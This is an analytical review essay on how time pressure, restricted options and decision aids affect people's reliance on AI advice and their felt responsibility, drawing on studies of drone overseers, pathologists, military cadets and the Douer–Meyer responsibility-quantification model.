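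Later researchers describe this study in opposite ways. Salatino and colleagues cite it as evidence that hurried people agree with many incorrect recommendations, while Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite it as evidence that people rely less on advice when time is critical. Both patterns can occur in the same data. If participants had accepted every recommendation, they would have performed as well as the aid. They did worse overall, so they must have rejected good advice more often than they corrected bad advice, although they also accepted some bad advice.

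Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found a clearer effect of time pressure on over-reliance in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. The 316 participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by working through short sets of logical rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before deciding, some only after making an initial decision, some had no help, and some had a mixture. Half of the conditions had a timer on the screen. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first were quicker and accepted more wrong answers than people in the other arrangements. The researchers did not find this pattern without time pressure.

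Their first experiment, with 159 people, suggests why the Brussels study might have missed such an effect. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. People changed their behaviour when they first met the timer, then mostly kept to the new behaviour, even in blocks without it. The Brussels participants also each worked under both time limits, so anyone who started with four seconds may have kept deciding quickly when they had 15, which would shrink the difference between the blocks. The conference paper does not give the order of the blocks.

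The order of information may also help explain why time pressure made no difference in the preprint. The Brussels participants saw the AI's recommendation only after going through the scenario themselves, and in the luggage task that order reduced some of the harm from time pressure. The preprint's result might not hold if a commander's screen showed the recommendation first.

Third, a choice between attacking and holding fire may be too coarse to show a stronger influence from the machine. Rosbach and colleagues tested this influence on a continuous scale by asking 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Half of the images had a time limit in each session.

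Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist's final answer is 50%. The answer has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. In the experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. Its influence was greater under the time limit, but still slightly less than that of the expert's own estimate.

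In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a correct estimate. The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it left the final answers further from the truth. A percentage can be slightly or very wrong, but a strike either happens or doesn't, so a stronger pull towards a bad recommendation appears in the results only if it changes the decision. The Brussels cadets could therefore have felt a stronger pull under the four-second limit without making more wrong strikes.

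One weakness of the pathology result is that two estimates of the same image made two weeks apart would differ somewhat even without an AI. An expert whose first estimate was far too high would probably give a lower one the second time, and so move closer to an accurate AI without being influenced by it. If hurried first estimates were more erratic, this would also make hurried experts look more dependent on the AI than they were.

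Another experiment, by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), supports the concern about time pressure. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants accepted or rejected automated recommendations for assigning unmanned vehicles to missions, and they detected fewer incorrect recommendations when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

These studies do not consistently show that less time leads to more over-reliance. Swaroop's puzzles and the vehicle task suggest that it does, the drone preprint does not, and the pathologists made worse errors but not more of them. The tasks differ in how hard the advice is to check. In the drone preprint, the wrong suggestions were obvious, so four seconds may have been enough to notice them, and participants who followed them anyway may have done so for reasons other than lack of time. Studies of hurried moral choices without a machine are also few and have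 produced mixed results, according to the University of Padua's *Pulling the lever in a hurry*.

### Labels that did not change who got shot

Australian researchers found no measurable influence of AI. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had trainee officers act as gunners protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched video clips in which a stranger appeared and took out an object, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. Shooting was correct if the object was a rifle or a gun, and wrong if it was a camera or a phone. Some clips had a text label, sometimes wrong, that imitated the output of vision AI, software that detects and names objects on a screen.

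In a first round with 54 cadets, the labels made no reliable difference, and the researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see. For a second round, with 27 other cadets, they darkened and blurred the clips. Correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still had no reliable effect.

In the first round, people decided correctly 78.6% of the time when the label was right, 78.2% when there was no label and 75.9% when the label was wrong. (The paper gives these figures for one of its two series of clips, but they match the average for both.) Each person saw 12 clips, so each percentage is probably based on about 216 decisions. The results are compatible with a true advantage of up to about ten percentage points for right labels over wrong ones. The second round was smaller, so the researchers could have missed an even larger effect there.

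The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels. The design suggests that the labels were wrong about half of the time, which would make them no help in telling a gun from a phone. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use an AI that is right about 80% of the time.

The labels made no measurable difference, even though people badly needed help with one object, a camera with an unusual shape. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the statistical model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if they held the camera, or 20% for the camera in the blurred clips. Most participants therefore shot the person with the camera. The researchers conclude the opposite, that participants tended to hesitate before pulling the trigger,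 because they report that decisions were correct 96% of the time when the right choice was to hold fire and 69% when it was to shoot. Those two figures are probably the shares of decisions to hold fire and decisions to shoot that turned out to be correct.

A correct label might have helped most in the camera clips. But the model estimated a single effect of labels for rifles and cameras together, so its results don't show whether correct labels prevented strikes on people holding cameras.

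The clips also ran for about 20 seconds, and some participants felt no urgency. The researchers note that people with ample time to look may depend less on labels. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about hurried gunners and does not contradict the Brussels results. A label that names an object is also weaker than a recommendation to attack, because the gunner can look at the object and still has to decide what to do.

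The gunners' own accounts differed from the measured effect. With blurred clips, 45% said wrong labels had made their decisions worse, compared with 34% with clear ones. The researchers believe participants often called a label helpful when it agreed with them, whether or not it was right.

### Formal authority without time

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue on legal and ethical grounds that a person who has the power to reject a machine's advice, but no time to judge it, does not have meaningful control. This extends the requirement of meaningful control from autonomous weapons to systems that only advise. They say decision-makers must be able to check whether the machine's information is correct, form a considered judgement about its recommendation, and foresee the likely effects of acting on it.

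Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two ways in which time runs short. In nuclear early warning the shortage is inherent, because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Supporters of AI expect it to identify launches faster and so give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system can raise a rare false alarm, that it may make mistakes no human would make, and that its reasoning is hard to inspect. Since a false alarm could start a nuclear war, people would have to verify each warning, which could use up the time saved.

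Time pressure can also come from superiors who want more output. One example is the Israeli military's alleged use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza, which the magazines +972 and Local Call reported from anonymous sources. According to those sources, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person the system had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The system reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases.

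A reviewer in that position also has reasons besides time pressure to agree with the machine. They may take the blame personally if they override it and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the machine if they accept bad advice. Amoroso and colleagues add that people tend to copy their superiors' lenient habits, and that a list of targets on a screen is easier to accept than to investigate.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether short time limits make people defer to machines, so they don't strongly support Amoroso and colleagues' account of automation bias. In the experiment closest to their subject, the effect of wrong advice did not grow under time pressure. These results don't refute their claim about control, which does not depend on how often people defer. A reviewer who approves a correct recommendation without time to check it would have approved a wrong one too, so the reviewer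 is no safeguard, even if the record contains no mistakes.

The Brussels time limits also can't be compared directly with the time that a target reviewer needs. The 20 seconds that the source described is longer than the 15 seconds that the experiment treated as low pressure, but the participants in Brussels were given the risks to civilians and allies as facts and only had to weigh them. A targeting officer has to find out whether the facts are true, which may mean reading a file or calling somebody, and 15 seconds can be plenty of time to weigh risks but too little to check them. The participants also had no superior counting their approvals.

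With four seconds to decide, participants still rated their responsibility at about 71 on a scale that ended at 100. For Amoroso and colleagues, one purpose of human control is to ensure that someone is accountable for the use of force. The ratings suggest that people accept responsibility even when they have almost no time to think. An army could therefore find operators who sincerely say that the decisions were theirs, even though the system gave them no chance to discover its mistakes.

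Amoroso and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow people down before high-stakes judgements, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training in scepticism towards the machine. The luggage and alien experiments suggest that the interface could let people look at the evidence before it shows the recommendation. Training may also help, since cadets at the US military academy at West Point became more appropriately sceptical of AI after it, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). But scepticism is of limited use to someone who has no time to act on it. An experiment closer to this problem would plant errors that participants could discover only by opening a second file, and vary whether they had time to open it.

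## Drone overseers allowed one, two, four or six options

People with four seconds to judge a machine's advice can still formally reject it, but a system can also restrict people openly by removing options. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people oversaw a delivery drone while a simulated AI left them one, two, four or six possible actions. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same participants' answers about who was responsible for a crash.

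The researchers included a one-option version, in which the overseer could only approve, because laws such as the EU's AI Act may require a human overseer even where that person has almost nothing to decide.

### Seven seconds to save the drone

The researchers recruited 280 people aged 18 to 71 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded six. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated flight. After 30 seconds, a sound announced an emergency, and highlighted icons showed the cause, such as strong wind, a broken propeller or a nearby obstacle. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. They then wrote their reasons and learned whether the drone had survived and, if not,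 why it had crashed.

Each participant belonged to one of four groups. In three of them, the AI greyed out and disabled some of the actions. On the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never removed it, so participants with one option always had the right one. For the groups with two and four options, the researchers also kept the wrong actions that people had chosen most often in an earlier study, to make the alternatives tempting.

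On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. The researchers wanted each participant to experience at least one crash so that they could ask everyone about responsibility.

Everyone had the same seven-second limit, so the experiment cannot show what effect time pressure had. The pressure was probably mild, because on average people decided in about three to four and a half seconds and rated the task below the middle of the scale for how demanding and hurried it felt.

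Participants filled in a questionnaire after flights 1, 5, 9 and 10, rating their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale. Two statements measured felt autonomy, the sense of making one's own decisions. One was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently," and the other, scored in reverse, was about being too restricted to decide much. Two more measured whether the work felt important and meaningful. The last questionnaire also asked directly whether participants had felt in control over the crash, but neither analysis covers the answers.

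### Better results, less autonomy

People with one option saved the drone almost every time, since they only had to accept that option. They also decided faster than the other groups and found the task less demanding than people with four or six options did.

The other three groups did much worse, and their overall accuracy did not differ reliably from one another. The researchers estimated from a statistical model that these groups chose correctly roughly 33% to 48% of the time at the start and about 60% of the time by the ninth flight. With two options, choosing at random would save half of the drones, so the AI helped this group little. Its early lead of about 15 percentage points over the group with six options had disappeared by the ninth flight. Removing the four least tempting actions probably made little difference because few people would have chosen them.

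Participants with one option felt less autonomy than those in each of the other groups. They also found the work less meaningful than participants with two or six options did, but the difference from the four-option group was not reliable. The groups did not differ in how much fun they had. The table shows the average ratings implied by the published model.

| Options | Autonomy, flight 1 | Autonomy, flight 9 | Autonomy, after the crash | Meaning, flight 1 | Meaning, flight 9 | Meaning, after the crash |
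|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.17 | 3.85 | 4.96 | 4.72 | 4.53 |
| Two | 4.62 | 4.81 | 4.36 | 5.08 | 5.18 | 5.16 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.82 | 4.79 | 4.96 | 5.27 | 5.22 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 4.79 | 5.27 | 5.43 | 5.38 |

After the first flight, the differences between the groups' autonomy ratings were small enough to be due to chance. The gap between the one-option and six-option groups then roughly doubled, from 0.45 points to 0.88 by the ninth flight. Faas and colleagues conclude that the effects of restriction grow over time. But the autonomy gap grew up to the ninth flight mostly because the other groups felt freer with practice, while the one-option group's rating barely moved. The growth wasn't steady either, as the gap between the one-option and two-option groups peaked at about one point after the fifth flight and had halved by the end.

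The ratings of meaning fit the researchers' conclusion better, because they fell with each questionnaire in the one-option group and rose slightly in the others. But the job lasted only ten decisions, all of them emergencies. A real overseer would spend most of a shift watching nothing happen, which might make the work feel meaningless regardless of the number of options.

### Why autonomy and accuracy rose together in some groups

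The group that felt least free did best. But within the groups that had two, four or six options, people who felt more autonomous chose correctly more often, by about 5 percentage points for each extra point in their autonomy rating.

Both patterns can be true because they have different causes. The one-option group differed from the rest because the AI's filter removed every possible mistake and nearly every reason to feel like a decision-maker. When the researchers analyzed people who had a real choice, they held the number of options constant, which left differences between people and perhaps between a person's good and bad rounds. Someone who understands the icons will usually find the right action, and will also agree that they can prevent crashes on their own.

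Faas and colleagues see the second pattern as support for a theory from work psychology that autonomy helps people perform. Performance could also affect how people rate their autonomy. Participants gave their ratings after learning whether they had saved the drone, and someone who has just crashed it has good reason to doubt their ability to prevent crashes. The statement they rated is partly about skill, so even a person with all six options might disagree with it. To show that autonomy itself improves decisions, an experimenter would have to raise it without changing the options or the feedback.

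The conflict between the groups also depends on the AI being perfect. People with one option could do little except accept it, so their accuracy was essentially the AI's. Since the others were right only about half the time, an AI right two times in three might still have beaten these novices, but it would probably not beat trained pilots.

### When the machine narrows the choice wrongly

In the experiment, the AI never removed an action that would have worked. On the tenth flight the one remaining option failed, but the other five would have failed too. If the AI had greyed out the right action, nobody in the restricted groups could have saved the drone, however well they understood the situation.

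A milder form of narrowing is to recommend one option and leave the others available. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, compared this with a more open design. They asked 450 people in Germany to look through a simulated social media feed and report two illegal posts under the right section of German criminal law. Of the 300 who had an AI assistant, half saw one suggested section with a reason, and half saw arguments for and against several sections, with none preselected. For each person, the assistant was right about one post and wrong about the other.

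When the assistant was wrong, 46% of people with a single suggestion chose the right section, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments for several. When it was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. If these figures are accurate, showing arguments for several sections gives more correct reports once the assistant is wrong more than about one time in seven. It also takes longer, with a median of 236 seconds when the assistant was correct, against 204 for the single suggestion. Drone overseers have seven seconds, which is too short to read several sets of arguments.

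### Feeling responsible for an unavoidable crash

After the tenth flight, participants rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and two similar statements about the system and its developer. They also rated their causal role (for example, whether they could have prevented the crash) and their knowledge (whether they could have foreseen it and understood why it happened). Faas and colleagues included the causal and knowledge ratings because philosophers commonly hold that people are responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it and understood enough about the situation.

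The table shows how much of the variation in the ranked answers the number of options explains, calculated from the reported test statistics.

| What participants rated | Share explained by the number of options |
|---|---|
| Their own responsibility | About 36% |
| Their own causal role | About 21% |
| Their own knowledge | About 6% |
| The system's responsibility | About 3% |
| The developer's responsibility | No reliable difference |

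People with one option felt much less responsible than those in the other groups. Ratings did not differ reliably among the groups with two, four and six options, so a single alternative was enough to restore the feeling. According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, judgements of the AI and the developer did not change, but the results section reports a small, reliable difference for the AI between one option and six. The one-option group mostly did not shift the responsibility they didn't feel to the AI or the developer, the other two parties on the questionnaire. The researchers did not ask about the company that would employ the overseer.

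Nobody could have prevented this crash, so the low ratings in the one-option group were arguably accurate. People with a choice had learned why their action failed and could easily suppose, wrongly, that another button would have worked, and they felt responsible. Having alternatives lets people imagine a better outcome, and that may matter more to felt responsibility than whether any alternative would have helped.

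This creates a temptation for designers, which Faas and colleagues point out. If two options produce as much felt responsibility as six, a company could add a useless second button and get overseers who sincerely accept the blame. The researchers call such options pseudo-choices, and argue that oversight based on them should not satisfy the law. The option to reject everything already worked like this, because doing nothing also crashed the drone. Participants rarely used it: 22 times with one option, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six, out of about 700 decisions in each group. (These add up to 50, though the researchers give a total of 44 elsewhere.)

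The researchers also infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because participants held it about as responsible as its developer. The wording cannot support this inference, because "the system was responsible" can mean only that the system caused the outcome, as when people say that a faulty brake was responsible for an accident without thinking that the brake did wrong.

### Sharing an unfair choice with a computer

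The drone experiment varied how restricted participants were, and all of them worked with a machine. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) compared deciding with a computer, with another person and alone. Its 399 participants, mostly students in Jena, played for real money without time pressure.

A participant who decided alone could either take €12 and leave a stranger €2, or give both of them €10. In a second version, two people made this choice separately, and the unfair split went ahead only if both chose it. In the third version, a computer replaced one of the two. A person still received the replaced player's share but had no say. The computer chose the unfair option as often as a randomly selected person in an earlier session had, and the participants knew this. About 61 people made decisions in each version.

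Before learning the result, participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible and how guilty they would feel if the unfair split went ahead. Kirchkamp and Strobel report that the type of partner had no effect on responsibility or guilt. People who shared the decision with a computer felt 2.35 points less responsible than those who shared it with a human, a difference that could easily be chance. People who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible than those with a human partner and about 16 points more responsible than those with a computer. Sharing the decision therefore weakened felt responsibility about as much with a computer as with a person.

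The result for guilt was different. People who decided alone felt an estimated 5 points guiltier than those with a human partner, which is only a small difference, and the data are compatible with anything from 6 points less to 16 points more. Perhaps guilt depends more on having picked the unfair option, and responsibility on how much the choice determined the result, but the study is too small to show that the two really differ.

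Participants felt 19 points more responsible for the other player's earnings when a computer made that player's choice. This makes sense because that player could no longer look after their own interests. An operator might also feel more responsible for a patient or colleague when a machine takes over that person's part in the decision.

The participants also rated a computer partner about 15 points less responsible than a human one but, as in Tolmeijer and colleagues' drone game, did not rate themselves more responsible to make up the difference. Responsibility ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, so the total can be lower when the partner is a machine.

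### Handing a donation to an AI

In the money game, the experimenters decided who had a partner, but Hüholt (2026) let participants choose whether to delegate a decision. In two experiments from this Karlsruhe dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, 5,639 participants could choose between two donations or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant. One donation was $5 for a mosquito net for one child, and the other was $7 for vitamin A for seven children. Those who delegated would not learn which donation was made.

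People delegated more readily to an AI than to a human. In the first experiment, with 800 mostly student participants, 17% of those who could delegate to the AI did, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a human. In the second, with a broader sample from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

The second experiment also measured responsibility on a scale from 1 to 5. The score averaged how responsible people felt, how responsible they wanted to be, and how much moral obligation they felt.

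| Who they could delegate to | Decided themselves | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 4.13 | 3.13 |
| Another participant | 3.97 | 3.21 |

Those who delegated had lower scores, and the difference was larger with the AI. This does not show that delegating lowered their sense of responsibility, because people who already wanted little responsibility had the most reason to delegate. Hüholt leaves open which came first.

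The published figures allow a partial check of whether delegating itself lowered responsibility. Since the experimenters assigned people to the AI or the human version, it is fair to compare everyone in one version with everyone in the other. Weighted by how many people delegated, the average responsibility score was about 3.85 with the AI and 3.83 with the human. If delegating had lowered responsibility by the full amounts in the table, the AI average should have been about 0.14 points lower than the human one, because more people delegated to the AI and each lost more. More likely, the AI attracted more of the people who felt less responsible anyway, which also raised the average among those who kept the decision. Delegating may still have some effect, but measuring it would have required a group that could not delegate.

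People also gave different reasons for delegating to the AI than to a human. In the first experiment, 30 of the 68 who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, compared with 1 of the 27 who delegated to a human. Thirteen who chose the AI and 12 who chose a human mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility, a much larger share of the second group. The AI had no special expertise, because it had learned from the choices of participants who decided for themselves, and the experimenters had told people nothing about its quality.

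Hüholt suggests that people raised their opinion of the AI to justify getting rid of the decision. Those who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such choices 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could only delegate to a human rated AI 2.47 in both cases. The difference is small, but the experimenters decided who faced a real donation, so existing opinions about AI cannot easily explain it.

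### People who work with language models

The machines in these experiments offered a button or a choice. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text that a person then uses, and researchers have mostly studied whether users feel the text is their own. That feeling is related to responsibility, but a manager can feel no ownership of a report and still accept the blame for sending it.

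In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), office workers who went without language models felt more ownership of what they produced, and some described earlier work done with the models as "not their own". They also spent more time on the work, which alone could explain the feeling. By contrast, *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025), an experiment with designers, found no reliable difference in agency or ownership between people who used a model and people who did not. Its authors conclude that using a model does not decrease either, but a non-significant difference cannot show that.

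Users who talk about responsibility directly tend to claim it. *Generative Confidants* (2026) reports interviews with people who turned to chatbots for emotional support. Most said they steered the conversation themselves, and many concluded that the user was mainly to blame if it went wrong. One said that nobody had forced the user to use the AI or advised them to trust it. That argument would not apply to a nurse whose hospital has bought a triage program, or to the drone overseers with one option.

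*The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) covers decisions under live pressure, in which interviewers received suggested questions from an AI while talking to someone. One interviewer insisted that asking a suggested question was "my responsibility. Because I'm the one choosing to ask." They also expected to feel "less guilty" if the question backfired. Someone like this might give the highest rating to "I was responsible" and still find the failure easier to bear, which would not show up in a questionnaire unless it also asked about guilt.

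## Felt responsibility compared with a calculated share

An interviewer who picks one of an AI's suggested questions can sincerely feel that the choice was their own. To check whether that feeling is accurate, a researcher needs an estimate of the person's share of responsibility that does not come from the person. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate one. In this model, the person's share is the part of their decisions that an outsider could not predict from the machine's output alone.

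Douer and Meyer call this causal responsibility, meaning the person's actual contribution to what happened. They distinguish it from the duties of a job and from legal and moral responsibility. A doctor may have the duty to triage every patient and still contribute almost nothing beyond what the program's output had already determined.

### Uncertainty measured in bits

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an event has several possible results, each with a probability p, its entropy in bits is

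H = −Σ p × log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Suppose an operator inspects batches of a product and stops half of them. Someone who knows nothing else can only guess what the operator will do with the next batch, so the uncertainty is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. An alarm also sounds for half of the batches, and the operator does what it indicates nine times in ten. Someone who knows whether the alarm sounded can now predict the decision with 90% confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is

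0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bit

The operator's share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty, 0.47 / 1, or 47%. In general, Douer and Meyer define it as

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, Y is everything the machine sensed, concluded and selected, and the vertical bar means "once we know". If the machine only gives an alarm and the person decides, Z is simply the person's choice, X. The formula then equals [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the choice and the alarm together. (Two of their later papers print H(X) instead of H(Y) in the numerator, which is a mistake.)

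The share measures how far a person's decisions departed from a fixed response to the machine, not how often the person overruled it or how good the decisions were. In the example, an operator who goes against the alarm once in a hundred decisions has a share of 8%, and one who does so once in four has a share of 81%. The share reaches 100% when the alarm is no help in predicting the operator's choice, as when the operator ignores it and tosses a coin. It is zero for someone who always obeys the alarm and for someone who always does the opposite.

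### What an ideal operator would contribute

The formula requires only a record of what the machine indicated and what the person did. To predict the share before anyone has used a system, Douer and Meyer use assumptions from signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments tell similar things apart.

Real targets on a screen might tend to be brighter than harmless objects, for example, although many are not. An observer's sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average harmless object as the observer perceives them. An observer who favours neither answer is right 69% of the time with a sensitivity of 1 and 87% of the time with a sensitivity of 2.3. The calculation assumes that the operator and the machine use different clues and give equal weight to each kind of error. It also assumes that the operator knows how good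 the machine is and uses it as well as possible.

Under these assumptions, an operator whose machine is more than twice as sensitive as they are has a share of responsibility below 20%, despite making every final decision. If the operator and machine are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40% to 60% when both are good and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because a poor machine helps even a poor operator very little.

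An operator's calculated share of responsibility also depends on values. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. The operator's share is under 10% when both use about the same threshold of evidence for attacking, but it rises to 40% to 50% when their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. An operator who disagrees with the designers about which errors are worse should rely less on the machine, even if it is more sensitive.

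In this model, the operator's share of responsibility is the same whether they must authorise each attack or can only abort it, because the same information reaches them either way. Readers in the triage blame study also judged nurses in these two roles alike. But the model leaves out time, and an operator who can only abort an attack can run out of time to do so.

### Sorting factory items with a warning light

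Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the ideal share with what people did and what they said about it. Sixty students, mostly in engineering, played factory quality inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Forty per cent of the items were defective, and these tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A light turned red for a suspected defect and green otherwise. The student accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether that was correct. Students gained one point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

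Half of the students had rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and half had easier ones. Everyone sorted 100 items with a poor light and 100 with a good one, in varying order. The first 50 items with each light were mainly practice. The researchers calculated the measured share by applying the entropy formula to the students' decisions.

In a second experiment, 30 students all had the hard rectangles and used two lights with the same high sensitivity. One balanced the two kinds of error as the students should have. The other was extremely cautious and turned red for 99.6% of the defective items, but also for 65% of the good ones.

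The table shows how accurate each student and each light was alone, at a neutral threshold. The last column is the students' average rating of their own contribution, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student alone | Light alone | Ideal share | Measured share | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
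| 69% (second experiment) | 87% | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 69% (second experiment) | Cautious light | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

As the model predicts, the measured share fell when the light was better and rose when the student was more able. The students took on a far larger share than they should have in one situation, when they were poor judges with a good light. An ideal student there would go against the light in fewer than 2 of every 100 decisions. The reported figures from a later experiment with the same pairing imply that students did so in about 15 of every 100.

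This extra involvement made the results worse. With the good light, the students who had hard rectangles reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the light alone, so they would have done better to copy the light every time.

Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the light's. That is probably part of the explanation, but the students did notice that one light was better. On average, participants rated the good light's ability 5.4 and the poor one's 3.9, and those with hard rectangles rated their own at 4.5. Perhaps they ranked themselves and the lights correctly but did not realise how rarely their own view should prevail. The researchers had also told them that their mission was to compare the two lights, which may have encouraged them to keep judging for themselves.

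When the cautious light was red, which meant a real defect only about half of the time, the students behaved almost ideally. When it was green, the item was good 99% of the time, so they should have accepted nearly every item, but many still judged by length.

### How well people judged their own share

Douer and Meyer conclude that the students judged their contribution "quite accurately". Across the six rows of the table, the ratings and the measured shares correlate at 0.94. This is good evidence that people notice when a better machine leaves them less to do. But the correlation is based on group averages, so it does not show whether an individual student who contributed more than the others knew it.

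The researchers also report that the normalised ratings in the second experiment were identical to the normalised measured shares. This means little because the experiment had only two conditions, and the common ways of normalising turn any two pairs of numbers into the same pair if both pairs increase or both decrease.

It is also hard to tell from the ratings whether people judged the size of their share correctly. If 1 on the scale meant 0% and 7 meant 100%, the students' ratings would be 12 to 32 percentage points below the measured share in every condition. But nobody had told the students to read the scale that way, so this gap doesn't prove that they underestimated their share.

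The students' opinion of the light seems to have affected the ratings more than their actual contribution did. In the second experiment, how able the students thought the light was accounted for about three quarters of the indirect effect of the conditions on the ratings, and the measured share accounted for less than a quarter. The students answered both sets of questions on the same form, so one set of answers may have influenced the other. If the pattern is real, a doctor who believes a triage program is excellent may report contributing little even after overruling it often.

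Students rated their own contribution through three statements about whether they used the light, relied on it more than on their own ability, and could have done as well without it. None of these contains the word "responsible". Another statement was closer to the ordinary meaning of the word: "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process." Students in every condition rated their agreement with this statement higher than their own contribution. In the first experiment, those with hard rectangles and the good light rated their agreement at 4.3 and their contribution at 2.5.

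Douer and Meyer again normalised these figures and concluded that people judge another person's responsibility much as they judge their own. The raw figures suggest instead that people can believe a machine did most of the work and still hold the human responsible. The comparison is imperfect because the statement is about "a human" and the others are about "I". Faas and colleagues found that the drone overseers with one option, whose calculated share would be close to zero, did feel much less responsible for the crash.

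### Judging somebody else's share

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) had 30 pairs of engineering students repeat the task with hard rectangles and both lights. One student in each pair made the decisions, and the other sat behind and watched. Both then answered the same questions about the student who had made the decisions.

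The deciders' measured share was 81% with the poor light and 49% with the good one, close to the earlier results. The ideal shares were again 69% and 12%.

| Who rated the decider's contribution | Poor light | Good light |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| The observer | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both groups rated the decider's contribution lower with the better light, but the observers' ratings fell less. If the scale is again read as running from 0% to 100%, the deciders judged the change more accurately, since their ratings fell by 33 points and the observers' by 18, while the measured share fell by 32.

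The researchers compare the observers' mistake to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and neglect their circumstances. They had expected observers to overrate the decider's responsibility mainly with the poor light, when mistakes are common, but the observers' ratings were higher than the deciders' only with the good light. A simpler explanation may be that when the decider agreed with the light, an observer could not see whether that was because of the light or the rectangle.

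The deciders rated the poor light's ability at about 3.7 and their own at 4.3, although the experimenters had made the two equal. Douer and Meyer suggest that people treat a machine's errors as typical of the machine and make more allowance for their own.

Managers may misjudge operators in a similar way. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applied the model to a common fault in the control room of a dairy factory. The automation was so much better than the operator at detecting the fault that an ideal operator would always have followed it, which made the operator's calculated share of responsibility zero. Managers still considered the operators more responsible for bad outcomes than Douer and Meyer thought justified. But a manager who calls an operator responsible may mean that watching the system was the operator's job, and a calculated share of zero does not contradict that.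 The study also covered only one type of failure in a fairly simple system.

### The careful checker who always agrees

If a doctor examines every patient before looking at a program's recommendation, and both are always right, the recommendation perfectly predicts the doctor's decision. The doctor's calculated share of responsibility is therefore zero, the same as for a colleague who accepts every recommendation without examining the patient.

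Suppose instead that the program is wrong about one patient in 100 and the doctor catches every error. If half of the patients need treatment, the doctor's share is about 8%. The careless colleague could have the same share by rejecting one recommendation in 100 at random, but would correct almost none of the program's errors and would add new ones.

The formula also cannot distinguish agreement from influence. A student who sorts every rectangle correctly without ever looking at the good light would have a calculated share of 56%. The light has no effect on this student's decisions, but it predicts most of them because it is right 87% of the time. Douer and Meyer argue that the share approaches 100% as the person's sensitivity increasingly exceeds the machine's, because the person's choices become independent of the machine's output. This holds only if the machine is nearly worthless, since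 a person and a machine that both classify the same items well will usually agree.

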